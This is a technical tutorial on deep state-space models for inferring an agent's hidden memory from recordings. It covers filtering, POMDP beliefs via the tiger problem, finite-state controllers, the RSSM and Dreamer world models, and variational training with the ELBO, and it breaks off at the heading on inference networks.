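# Deep state-space models for inferring an agent's hidden internal state

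## What is hidden when an agent acts, and from whom?

A state-space model is a statistical model of something that changes over time and that nobody observes directly. It assumes a hidden state, a rule for how that state changes from one step to the next, and a rule for how it generates the data. Engineers developed such models to track physical objects. A GPS receiver infers its position from the arrival times of satellite signals, and the guidance system of the Apollo 11 lunar module combined its sensor readings on the same principle (Särkkä and Svensson, 2023, *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*). A deep state-space model has the same structure but uses neural networks for the rules.

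A state-space model might also recover an agent's memory from a recording of what the agent observes and does. The agent (a person, an animal or a program) acts on partial information and on a memory state that it carries from each step to the next. This state is hidden from the onlooker, meaning whoever fits the model to the recording, much as an aircraft's true position is hidden from a radar operator.

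The agent must infer the world state, meaning the facts about its surroundings that it cannot see, while the onlooker must infer the agent's internal state. Both problems call for the same mathematics, so it is easy to mistake a solution to one for a solution to the other.

### The state-space model

Write $z_t$ for the latent state at step $t$, the unobserved variable in the model, and $y_t$ for the data at that step. The model has three parts: an initial distribution $p(z_1)$, a transition model $p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})$, and an emission distribution $p(y_t \mid z_t)$. Together they fix the probability of any sequence of $T$ steps:

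$$p(z_{1:T}, y_{1:T}) = p(z_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid z_t).$$

The formula contains two assumptions. The next latent state depends on the past only through the present one (the Markov property), and each piece of data depends only on the latent state at its own step. $z_t$ must therefore contain everything from the past that affects the future, which makes the model suitable for both memory and moving objects.

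The two classical cases differ in what kind of thing $z_t$ is. In a hidden Markov model it takes one of finitely many values, and the transition model is a table of probabilities for moving from each value to each other value. In the linear-Gaussian model it is a vector of real numbers. Roweis and Ghahramani (1999), in *A Unifying Review of Linear Gaussian Models*, write that case as

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = C z_t + v_t,$$

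where $A$ and $C$ are fixed matrices and $w_t$ and $v_t$ are independent Gaussian noise. The pattern of dependence is identical in both cases, so the algorithms for inference have the same structure too, a point that Minka (1998) works out in *From Hidden Markov Models to Linear Dynamical Systems*.

The two main forms of inference in such a model are filtering and smoothing. Filtering estimates the latent state at a given time from the data up to that time, while smoothing uses the whole sequence, including later data. An analyst reconstructing a ship's voyage can smooth, and will usually get more precise estimates than the navigator, who needed each position at the time and had to filter.

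Filtering proceeds by two moves at every step, which Lin and Michailidis (2024) set out in *Deep Learning-based Approaches for State Space Models*. The first pushes the previous estimate through the transition model to predict the new latent state. The second reweights that prediction by how well each possible state explains the new data:

$$p(z_t \mid y_{1:t}) \;\propto\; p(y_t \mid z_t)\int p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\,p(z_{t-1} \mid y_{1:t-1})\,dz_{t-1}.$$

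In a hidden Markov model the integral is a sum. Smoothing takes the results of this forward pass and runs a second pass backwards, so that each estimate also reflects later data.

Rudolf Kalman published the filtering recursion for the linear-Gaussian model, now called the Kalman filter, in 1960. A Gaussian distribution stays Gaussian under linear maps and Gaussian noise, so a mean and a covariance describe the estimate completely. At each step the filter moves the mean forward and then shifts it towards the new measurement. The shift is larger when the measurement is more precise relative to the prediction. The amount of computation per step doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. Lin and Michailidis note that the integrals rarely have a closed form outside these two classical cases.

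### What the agent has to infer

An agent also acts, and its actions change what happens next. The standard model of that situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a set of world states, a set of actions and a set of observations, together with three functions:

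- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- $O(o \mid s', a)$ is the probability of observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.
- $R(s, a)$ is the expected immediate reward.

The agent never sees $s$. It has to choose actions that bring a high total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted.

Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent into two components. A state estimator maintains a belief $b$, which assigns a probability $b(s)$ to every world state, and a policy maps the belief to an action. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

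$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)}{P(o \mid a, b)}.$$

The sum predicts the world's new state, the factor $O$ corrects this prediction using the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add to one. This is the filtering recursion of a hidden Markov model with the agent's actions as an extra input, so the belief is a filtering distribution, which the agent computes using its model of its surroundings.

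A small example from the same paper illustrates the belief update. Four squares lie in a row. The third is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look alike. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, but the agent stays put if the move would take it into a wall. The agent starts with equal probability on the three ordinary squares, moves east and does not see the goal. Its probabilities for the four squares, from west to east, become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, even though it has seen only squares that look alike, because a move east from the second square would probably have reached the goal.

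The update uses the history only through $b$. The next world state depends on earlier events only through the current state, and the observation depends only on the action and the new state. Two histories that produce the same belief therefore produce the same forecasts of all later events, whatever the agent does. The belief is a sufficient statistic of the history, so an agent that has it gains nothing from also keeping the record of past actions and observations.

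That conclusion assumes that the agent's $T$ and $O$ are correct. An agent with a wrong model can apply the same formula, and the result is still its belief, but the probabilities may not match how often each world state actually occurs. The agent may even discard useful evidence. For example, if it treats an informative sensor as pure noise, the sensor's readings never change its belief.

### The tiger behind the door

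Most of what follows uses an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, in which an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent gains 10 points if it opens the safe door and loses 100 if it opens the tiger's door. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point. When it listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side with probability 0.15. Once the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

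The problem is deliberately simple. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, uses it for that reason but notes that it lacks the meaningful dynamics of robot tasks. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, still includes it with the same probabilities and rewards.

With only two world states, the belief is a single number, the probability $b$ that the tiger is on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction half of the update changes nothing and only the reweighting remains. A left growl multiplies the odds of "left" against "right" by $0.85/0.15$, about 5.7, and a right growl divides them by the same factor. From even odds, after $n$ more left growls than right growls,

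$$\frac{b}{1-b} = \left(\frac{0.85}{0.15}\right)^{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{0.85^{n}}{0.85^{n} + 0.15^{n}}.$$

The belief depends only on the net count, the number of left growls minus the number of right growls, and not on their order or total number. Hearing left, right, left therefore gives the same belief as hearing a single left. The belief is 0.85 at a net count of one and $0.7225/0.745$, about 0.97, at a net count of two.

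An agent with belief $b$ that opens the right-hand door expects $10b - 100(1-b) = 110b - 100$ points. This is $-6.5$ at a net count of one, a bigger loss than the penalty for listening again, and about $+6.7$ at a net count of two. An agent with only one action left should open a door if its belief that the tiger is behind the other one exceeds 0.9. *Convex Is Back* (2025), which uses the tiger problem to test a learning method, likewise describes the optimal policy as listening until the belief crosses a threshold.

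The best action also depends on how many actions remain. Kaelbling and colleagues find that with two actions left, the agent should never open a door first, however sure it is of the tiger's location. Opening a door resets the tiger, so the agent would take its last action without knowing where the tiger is. It does better to listen first and then decide. Over a long horizon, the optimal plan is to listen until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, then open the door on the side with fewer growls.

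An agent that follows this rule opens the tiger's door about three times in a hundred, which matches its belief of 0.97 because its model is correct. If the agent instead assumed that its hearing was right only 65 per cent of the time, its belief at a net count of two would be about 0.78, while the tiger would still be on the indicated side 97 times in a hundred.

### A memory with no probabilities in it

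The rule mentions growls and doors and never a probability. A counter can run it:

| Net count (left minus right) | Action | Next count after a left growl | Next count after a right growl | Matching belief that the tiger is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | open left door | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| −1 | listen | 0 | −2 | 0.15 |
| 0 | listen | +1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| +1 | listen | +2 | 0 | 0.85 |
| +2 | open right door | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |

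Deleting the last column would not change the counter's behaviour. Kaelbling and colleagues derive such a machine, which they call a plan graph, automatically from the solution of the POMDP. They find it surprising that going through a continuous space of beliefs produces something so small.

The general term is finite-state controller. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) defines one by a finite set of nodes, a starting node, an action for each node, and a rule that gives the next node for each observation. Some versions choose the action or the next node at random. The number of nodes an agent needs depends on the problem. When Kaelbling and colleagues cut the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the optimal agent waited for a lead of five growls, and the counter grew from five nodes to eleven. At a lead of four, the belief was already 0.92,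 above the threshold for a single decision, but the agent still listened because it had a long future.

*Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) quantifies this as the smallest loss in value, compared with optimal control, that is possible with $B$ bits of memory. A controller with that much memory can have up to $2^B$ nodes. In the tiger problem, the loss is zero at three bits, because five nodes are enough for optimal control and three bits allow eight.

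A belief, a counter and a list of recent observations are all instances of one scheme, which Sinha and Mahajan (2024) describe in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*. The agent holds a memory state $m_t$, updates it from the last action and the new observation, and acts on the result:

$$m_{t+1} = \phi(m_t, o_{t+1}, a_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid m_t).$$

The belief is the special case in which $m_t$ is a probability distribution and $\phi$ is Bayes' rule. Sinha and Mahajan give a condition under which an agent can rely on a memory of any kind without losing expected reward: the expected reward of each action and the memory's next value must be as predictable from the memory as from the full history. An unlimited count of growls meets this condition. Strictly speaking, the five-node counter does not, since an agent that kept listening at +2 could reach a lead of three, which the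 counter cannot store. The counter is still optimal because an agent that follows the rule never reaches a lead of three.

Other memories do lose reward. Take an agent that remembers only its last two steps and opens a door when both brought a growl on the same side. After right, left, left, it opens the right-hand door, although the net count is one and the expected result is $-6.5$. *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) treats such a truncated record as an approximate belief and measures its distance from the true one along the paths the agent takes. In the example, the truncated record supports a belief of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, while the full record supports 0.85. The paper also finds that the memory has to retain the agent's own past inputs. In the tiger problem, the agent needs to remember when it last opened a door because growls from before then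 give no information about where the tiger is now.

Real agents probably act on something less than a full belief. Tracking a full belief takes a lot of computation and requires a model of the surroundings, which an agent that learns by trial and error may not have. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decision-making under uncertainty* that finding the best policy for a POMDP is undecidable in general. Restricting the agent to finite memory makes the problem decidable, but the resulting policy may be worse.

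### What the onlooker has to infer

Sinha and Mahajan wrote their two equations for the designer of an agent, but to an outside observer the same equations are a state-space model of the agent itself. The update $\phi$ is the transition model, the policy $\pi$ is the emission distribution, and the agent's observations are inputs.

| | The agent's problem | The onlooker's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variable | world state | memory state |
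| Evidence | the agent's observations and its own actions | the recorded observations and actions |
| Transition | how the surroundings change | how the agent updates its memory |
| Emission | what the agent observes | what the agent does |
| Result | a belief | a posterior over latent states |

In the tiger problem, the agent tries to infer which door hides the tiger, while the onlooker tries to infer the value of the agent's counter. A fitted model can recover either, depending on which data it models. A model of the growls alone needs a latent state for the tiger's position but not for the counter. A model of the actions, given the growls, needs a latent state that tracks the same information as the counter. The onlooker's task is harder if the onlooker cannot hear the growls.

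Filtering and smoothing also give different results here. Suppose the growls come from the left, right, left and left. The agent's belief that the tiger is on the left runs 0.85, 0.50, 0.85, 0.97. An onlooker with the complete recording can smooth, and since the tiger has not moved, the smoothed probability is 0.97 at all four steps. For step two, that is the better estimate of where the tiger was, but a bad estimate of the agent's belief, which was 0.50 and rightly led it to listen again. Smoothing the world state therefore does not recover what the agent believed. Smoothing the agent's memory state is legitimate, because later actions are evidence of what was in its memory earlier.

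An onlooker who correctly infers an agent's memory state still can't tell from it what probabilities the agent assigns. A count of two implies a probability of 0.97 if the accuracy of a growl is 0.85, but only 0.78 if the accuracy is 0.65, and the counter doesn't contain the accuracy. Two agents with different beliefs can therefore show the same behaviour.

Roweis and Ghahramani distinguish two kinds of application. In some, the modeller knows beforehand what the hidden states are, such as the position and momentum of a tracked object, and can write down the equations from physics. In others, such as speech recognition when they were writing, the modeller learns the equations from data, and the particular values of the hidden states may mean nothing. The onlooker of an agent usually starts in the second situation, with no equations for the agent's memory, but hopes to find a latent state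 whose values mean something, as in the first.

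## How does a deep state-space model carry memory forward?

The neural networks in a deep state-space model can learn much more complicated rules than the fixed matrices of the linear-Gaussian model, but the latent state still has to contain everything from the past that affects the future. Designs differ in how much of the state is random and in how past observations enter it.

### The deep Markov model

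Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag (2017), in *Structured Inference Networks for Nonlinear State Space Models*, proposed the deep Markov model, which has the same pattern of dependence as a hidden Markov model but a latent state made of real numbers. With actions as inputs, its two rules are

$$z_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),\; \sigma^2(z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big), \qquad y_t \sim p\big(y_t \mid F(z_t)\big).$$

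The functions $\mu$, $\sigma^2$ and $F$ are neural networks. $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ output the mean and variance of each component of the next latent state. $F$ outputs the parameters of the data's distribution, such as the probability that each piano note sounds.

The basic model has no actions. Krishnan and colleagues added them to model the health records of 5,000 diabetic patients, which they divided into 18 three-month steps. The actions were prescriptions for eight drugs, and they entered the transition but not the emission, so a drug could change a patient's test results only by changing the latent state. The researchers then inferred the latent states of 800 other patients up to their first prescription of metformin, a common first treatment, and ran the model forward twice, once with the real prescriptions and once with none. High blood sugar was more common in the runs without drugs,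 as doctors would expect, although nobody could observe what would have happened to these patients without treatment.

In this model, only $z_t$ carries information from one step to the next. The emission network receives only the current latent state, and the transition network receives only the previous latent state and the action. If a blood test from two years ago still matters, $z_t$ has to retain its effect through eight transitions.

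To make this easier, Krishnan and colleagues gave the transition a gate. For each component of the state, a number $g_t$ between 0 and 1 mixes a linear prediction with a non-linear one, $n_t$:

$$\mu_t = (1-g_t)\odot(W z_{t-1} + b) + g_t \odot n_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies component by component. Training starts with $W$ as the identity matrix and $b$ at zero, so a component whose gate is nearly closed has a mean close to its previous value.

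They also added direct links from each observation to the next latent state and the next observation. This improved the fit on all four collections of piano music. The average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) fell from 6.39 to 6.29 on one collection and from 6.83 to 6.36 on another. The latent state had evidently not carried all the useful information. Part of the gain may come from notes that last for more than one step.

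### Why random transitions lose information

The transition adds noise even when its mean is a perfect copy of the previous value. Suppose one component starts at +1 if the first growl came from the left and −1 if it came from the right, and each step copies it with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The noise variances add up, so after 25 steps the standard deviation is 0.5, and the sign of the component is still correct about 98 per cent of the time. After 100 steps the standard deviation is 1, and the sign is correct about 84 per cent of the time.

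A variance of zero would prevent the loss. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, note that training could in theory set the variance to zero for some components, but may not do so in practice. One likely reason is that the training objective penalises any mismatch between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the data. For a Gaussian transition with variance $\sigma^2$, an error of $\delta$ in the mean adds $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ to the penalty. Predictions are poor early in training, and a small variance makes the penalty for those errors very large, so training tends to keep the variance up. Krishnan and colleagues' network also computes the variance with a function that approaches zero but never reaches it.

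A non-linear transition can also preserve some kinds of information by moving a component's mean to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, instead of copying the component. With noise of standard deviation 0.3, the component then lands on the wrong side of zero only about once in 2,300 steps. A purely random state could therefore store the tiger counter, which has five values, for a long time. It would do worse with a continuous quantity, such as the exact position of an object that has moved out of view, because there is no fixed set of points to return to.

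### The recurrent state-space model, line by line

Hafner and colleagues dealt with the problem by making part of the state noiseless. Their model, the recurrent state-space model or RSSM, belongs to PlaNet, an agent that learns to control simulated robots from camera images. With $o_t$ for the image and $r_t$ for the reward, the RSSM consists of

$$\begin{aligned}
h_t &= f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) && \text{(recurrent state)}\\
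z_t &\sim p(z_t \mid h_t) && \text{(random state, predicted)}\\
z_t &\sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) && \text{(random state, inferred by the encoder)}\\
o_t &\sim p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) && \text{(decoder)}\\
r_t &\sim p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) && \text{(reward model)}.
\end{aligned}$$

The latent state is now the pair $(h_t, z_t)$. It still has the Markov property, because the pair at one step and the action determine the distribution of the pair at the next step.

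The function $f$, which updates the recurrent state $h$, is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network whose gates control how much of each component of $h$ to keep and how much to overwrite. In PlaNet, $h$ has 200 components. The update adds no noise, so a component can in principle stay unchanged for as long as its gate stays closed. In practice, training limits how long the model remembers, because PlaNet learns from 50-step sequences and gets no direct training signal for remembering anything longer.

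The **random state** is a vector of 30 numbers, each with its own mean and variance. Before the image arrives, the model predicts a distribution over the state's possible values, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$. The encoder then uses the image to produce a second, usually narrower distribution. These two steps correspond to the prediction and correction steps of a filter, except that a network outputs the corrected distribution directly instead of computing it with Bayes' rule.

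Access to $h_t$ lets the encoder give different codes to situations that look the same but have different histories. The encoder in Ha and Schmidhuber's earlier world model (2018) could not do this because it received only the current image. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) identifies this as a main weakness of that design.

The decoder's weights can hold general facts about what scenes look like, but the decoder carries nothing from one step to the next. It gives the model a rich training signal, but PlaNet plans without generating images. At every step, the agent compares thousands of action sequences, each 12 steps long, by running the first two lines forward and adding up the predicted rewards.

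An image can affect $h$ only through a sample of $z$. Hafner and colleagues imposed this restriction because the network could otherwise copy images straight through to the decoder and leave the random state unused. As a result, $h_t$ is deterministic only given the earlier samples and actions. Two passes over the same recording draw different samples and end with different values of $h_t$.

The tiger problem shows how freely an RSSM can divide information between its random part, $z_t$, and its recurrent part, $h_t$. A deep Markov model fitted to the growls could use $z_t$ for the tiger's side, and the net count would then affect only the posterior. In an RSSM, $z_t$ could instead record the latest growl while $h_t$ keeps the count. The prediction $p(z_t \mid h_t)$ would then give a left growl a probability of 0.5 at a count of zero, 0.745 at one and about 0.83 at two. Both models predict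 the growls equally well, but in this RSSM the evidence about the tiger's position would be in $h_t$, because $z_t$ would hold only the latest sound.

World-model papers often call the RSSM's latent state a "belief state", and Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, classifies the Dreamer agents, PlaNet's successors, this way. In these systems the RSSM is part of the agent, which acts on $(h_t, z_t)$, so the pair is the agent's memory state. Kim treats an exact belief as the ideal that such models approximate, but this classification doesn't establish how close they come. A model fitted by an outside observer need not match anything in the agent.

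### What happens without one of the two parts

Hafner and colleagues trained three versions of PlaNet: one with the full RSSM, one with only a GRU, and one with only random transitions. They used six simulated control tasks from a standard set, with five training runs for each. In one task the agent swings up a pole on a cart that can leave the camera's view, and in another it is rewarded only for catching a ball in a cup.

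The random state and the recurrent state both mattered on all six tasks. The version without a random state did not learn at all. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the tasks are random from the agent's point of view, because the first image doesn't fully reveal the starting position. They add that noise may lead the planner to choose safer actions, and that a deterministic model makes it easy for the planner to exploit prediction errors. The version without a recurrent state also did worse than the full model, which they attribute to its difficulty remembering information over many steps.

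"Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels" presents this comparison as learning curves and gives final scores only for the full model. The scores below are out of 1,000. The D4PG algorithm learns from the same kind of images without a world model. The last column uses PlaNet's planner with the true simulator in place of the learned model.

| Task | PlaNet, 1,000 episodes | D4PG, 100,000 episodes | Planner with true simulator |
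|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 821 | 862 | 850 |
| Reacher | 832 | 967 | 964 |
| Cheetah run | 662 | 524 | 656 |
| Finger spin | 700 | 985 | 825 |
| Cup catch | 930 | 980 | 993 |
| Walker walk | 951 | 968 | 994 |

On the cartpole and cheetah tasks, planning with the learned model worked about as well as planning with the simulator, so the latent state must have contained most of what the planner needed. Hafner and colleagues tested this more directly by freezing the model and training small networks to read the simulator's true positions and velocities from the latent state. The latent state contained most of this information, and the model could carry it forward well beyond the planner's 12 steps.

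The comparison is weaker evidence about memory in particular, because it measures reward and most of these tasks require little information from the distant past. Some of the random-only model's disadvantage also came from its activation function, since a smoother one improved its performance but made little difference to the RSSM.

### The main variants

Four years before PlaNet, Chung and colleagues had already combined a recurrent network with random latent variables, in *A Recurrent Latent Variable Model for Sequential Data* (2015). Their variational recurrent neural network, or VRNN, beat ordinary recurrent networks on natural speech. It also beat a version of itself in which the random variables did not depend on the past. *Variational Recurrent Models for Solving Partially Observable Control Tasks* (2019), which uses a modified VRNN inside an agent, writes the recurrent update as

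$$d_t = f(d_{t-1}, z_t, o_t).$$

Some models feed the observation $o_t$ directly into the memory, which an RSSM does not allow. The prediction of $z_t$ then depends on all earlier observations and latent variables, as *Semi-Implicit Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes. This helps accuracy, but to predict several steps ahead the model has to generate each observation and feed it back in. Hafner and colleagues avoided this because generating images takes a lot of computation. Feeding observations into the memory also makes the random variable $z_t$ harder to interpret, since the memory $d_t$ may already hold most of what a reader hopes to find in $z_t$.

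*Dynamical Variational Autoencoders*, a review by Girin, Leglaive and colleagues (2021), covers two quite different designs with "Kalman" in their names. The deep Kalman filter is essentially the deep Markov model under an earlier name, and its transitions are non-linear. The Kalman variational autoencoder keeps a linear-Gaussian model at its core. One network compresses each image into a short code $c_t$, and the latent state generates the codes through linear equations. A recurrent network computes the matrices in these equations at each step from the earlier codes. Given the codes, the ordinary Kalman filter and smoother compute the posterior exactly, which no other model in this group allows.

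| Model | The random state $z_t$ depends on | The data depend on | How past observations enter the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Markov model | $z_{t-1}$, $a_{t-1}$ | $z_t$ | through $z$ only |
| VRNN | $d_{t-1}$ | $d_{t-1}$, $z_t$ | directly into $d$, and through $z$ |
| Kalman variational autoencoder | $z_{t-1}$, linearly | $c_t$, which is linear in $z_t$ | through $z$, and through the choice of matrices |
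| RSSM | $h_t$ | $h_t$, $z_t$ | through samples of $z$, which feed $h$ |

Later Dreamer agents changed the form of the random state but kept the same dependencies. The first Dreamer used continuous latent variables, as PlaNet did, while DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 use categorical ones, which each take one of a fixed number of values. In *ARROW* (2026), which follows DreamerV3, $z_t$ consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, so one sample can carry at most 160 bits.

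Categorical variables suit situations with distinct outcomes. If a corridor may lead to a red room or a blue one, a single categorical variable can give each a probability of one half. A Gaussian has one peak, so the decoder has to learn to turn one half of a smooth range into a red room and the other half into a blue one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the choice between categorical and Gaussian variables as a design parameter, and researchers still use both. For example, the robot controller in *DWMP* (2026), which uses depth images to steer a humanoid over obstacles, has an RSSM with Gaussian latents.

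### The other "state-space models"

Since about 2021, "state-space model" has also been the name of a type of neural network layer, of which S4 and Mamba are the best known. At its simplest, such a layer takes an input $u_t$ and computes

$$s_t = A s_{t-1} + B u_t, \qquad x_t = C s_t.$$

These are the linear-Gaussian equations with an input added and both noise terms removed. Lin and Michailidis distinguish classical state-space models, which are hypotheses about how the data arose, from S4 and its relatives, which are components that map an input sequence to an output sequence. Without noise, the inputs determine the state exactly, so there is no posterior over it to infer.

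Engineers like these layers because they handle long sequences efficiently. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the computation they require grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. Mamba, which lets the transition depend on the input, performs comparably to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and processes data about five times as fast.

Recall to Imagine (R2I), a relative of DreamerV3, is a state-space model in both senses. It computes $h_t$ with a modified S4 layer instead of the GRU and keeps a random $z_t$.

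If the recording contains every growl the agent heard, and the agent updates its counter without any randomness, a deterministic layer could reproduce the counter exactly. If the recording leaves out the growls, it is compatible with several values of the counter. A deterministic layer may still predict the agent's actions well, but its state summarises the onlooker's evidence and does not stand for any particular value of the counter. A random latent state can represent the possible values separately and give each a probability.

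### World models in 2026

The Dreamer line has moved away from the RSSM. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present Dreamer 4, which uses a transformer that processes a window of recent video frames. For the video game Minecraft, the window is 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. People playing inside the learned simulation could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the simulation stays consistent only over that window, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change. A recurrent state has no fixed cut-off, though it may lose information sooner.

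Other designs have dropped memory from the state. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) examines world models that predict compressed representations of future images rather than the images themselves. Their designers gave up recurrent states in exchange for stable, parallel training, and their planners use a state that comes from a single frame, which does not show how fast anything is moving. The paper acknowledges that its criticism does not apply to PlaNet and Dreamer, whose states include $h_t$.

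*TransDreamer* (2022) argued that the RSSM's deterministic path inherits the weaknesses of recurrent networks. An experiment by Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026), in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives some idea of how serious those weaknesses are. It compared three systems related to Dreamer in Memory Maze, where an agent has to find coloured objects repeatedly in a maze it sees only from the inside. In the smallest maze, DreamerV3, which uses a GRU, scored 32.7, above the human average of 26.4. In the largest, it scored 6.0, while a transformer version scored 23.1, R2I scored 20.3 and people averaged 67.7. With four times as much training, R2I reached 42.0. The three systems also differ in other ways, so the gaps are not purely due to the sequence layer.

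The transformer and R2I versions gain speed by processing all steps in parallel. To do this, their encoders infer $z_t$ from the current observation alone, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's model, so only $h_t$ carries information from earlier steps.

Burchi and colleagues also stored memory in the network's weights. Their agent continues to train its world model during each test episode, which raised R2I's best score in the largest maze from 42.0 to 54.1. Freezing the encoder and decoder during this training made no real difference, so what the agent learned about the particular maze must have gone into the other parts. An observer who modelled only the agent's recurrent state would miss some of its memory.

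New work continues to build on the RSSM. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) is especially relevant here because it models a game in which two players hold private information. Its central RSSM receives both players' observations and actions and tracks the state of the game. Each player also has its own recurrent network, which receives only what that player has seen and done, and the player acts on that network's output. The model therefore represents the world state separately from the players' memory states.

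## How is such a model trained with variational inference?

Training a deep state-space model means finding network weights that make the recorded data probable. With neural networks in the transition and emission, the log-likelihood of the data cannot be computed exactly, so variational inference replaces it with a lower bound that can be estimated. Gradient ascent then repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that increases this bound. A second network is trained to keep the bound close to the true log-likelihood.

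### Why the likelihood is out of reach

The recording never shows the latent state, so the likelihood has to include every path that the latent state could have taken:

$$p(y_{1:T}) = \int p(z_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid z_t)\,dz_{1:T}.$$

(Actions enter as extra inputs, and the formulas here leave them out.)

In principle, a hidden Markov model has the same problem. With five latent values, as in the tiger counter, a recording of 20 steps allows $5^{20}$ paths, about 95 trillion. The filtering recursion avoids listing them by merging all paths that arrive at the same value, so each step needs only 25 products. A latent state of 30 real numbers, the size of PlaNet's random state, has too many possible values for this to work. Even a coarse grid with ten points per dimension would have $10^{30}$ points.

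It doesn't help much either to draw paths from the transition model and average the probability that each path gives to the data, because very few paths fit a long sequence. If one draw in ten fits the data at each step, only about one path in $10^{50}$ fits all of a 50-step sequence. A useful sampler has to take the data into account when it proposes a path.

### The evidence lower bound

Let $q(z_{1:T} \mid y_{1:T})$ be such a sampler, a distribution over latent paths that may depend on the data. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the integral into an average over its samples:

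$$\log p(y_{1:T}) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(y_{1:T}, z_{1:T})}{q(z_{1:T} \mid y_{1:T})}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log\frac{p(y_{1:T}, z_{1:T})}{q(z_{1:T} \mid y_{1:T})}\right].$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The bound follows from Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm is concave, the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs. For 0.1 and 0.9, the log of the average is −0.69 and the average of the logs is −1.20.

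*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) works through the same algebra and shows that the gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from $q$ to the model's exact posterior, where $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$. The divergence is zero, and the bound is exact, only when $q$ equals the exact posterior.

A model of the tiger problem's growls shows this with numbers. Its latent state is the tiger's side, with a prior probability of one half each, and the data are two growls from the left. The exact log-likelihood is $\log 0.3725 = -0.99$. Three choices of $q$ give:

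| Probability that $q$ gives to "left" | Average log-probability of the growls | KL divergence from the prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −2.06 | 0 | −2.06 |
| 0.97 (the exact posterior) | −0.43 | 0.56 | −0.99 |
| 1.00 | −0.33 | 0.69 | −1.02 |

An approximate posterior that is certain about the hidden state explains the growls best, but the increase in its KL penalty outweighs the improvement in fit. If the posterior ignores the growls and stays equal to the prior, the KL penalty is zero but the fit is poor.

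### What each term rewards

In a sequence model, the ELBO splits into terms for the individual steps. Krishnan and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_t \mid z_t)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_1 \mid y_{1:T})\,\|\,p(z_1)\big) - \sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, y_{1:T})\,\|\,p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

The reconstruction term, $\log p(y_t \mid z_t)$, is larger for latent states from which the decoder gives high probability to the observation $y_t$. For images with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, maximizing this term is equivalent to minimizing the squared pixel error.

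The KL term penalises the difference between the latent state inferred from the data and the one the transition model predicted a step earlier. Training can reduce this difference by improving the prediction, which is usually what the modeller wants, or by inferring less from the data, which leads to the method's main failure, posterior collapse.

Splitting the KL divergence by step also makes the gradients less noisy, because each term compares two Gaussians and has an exact formula, whereas estimating the divergence between whole paths would require sampling.

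Klushyn, Kurle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Matters*, first presented in 2021, that many combinations of reconstruction and KL add up to the same ELBO. A model can therefore score well with accurate reconstructions but a poor transition model. In *Deep Bayesian Filtering for Nonlinear Structural System Identification*, Liu, Vlachas and Chatzi (2026) used a simulated building frame in an earthquake to measure how much reconstructions can overstate a model's ability to forecast. Their models' errors were three to five times smaller when the models had the measurements than when they had to forecast the motion without them.

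### The inference network

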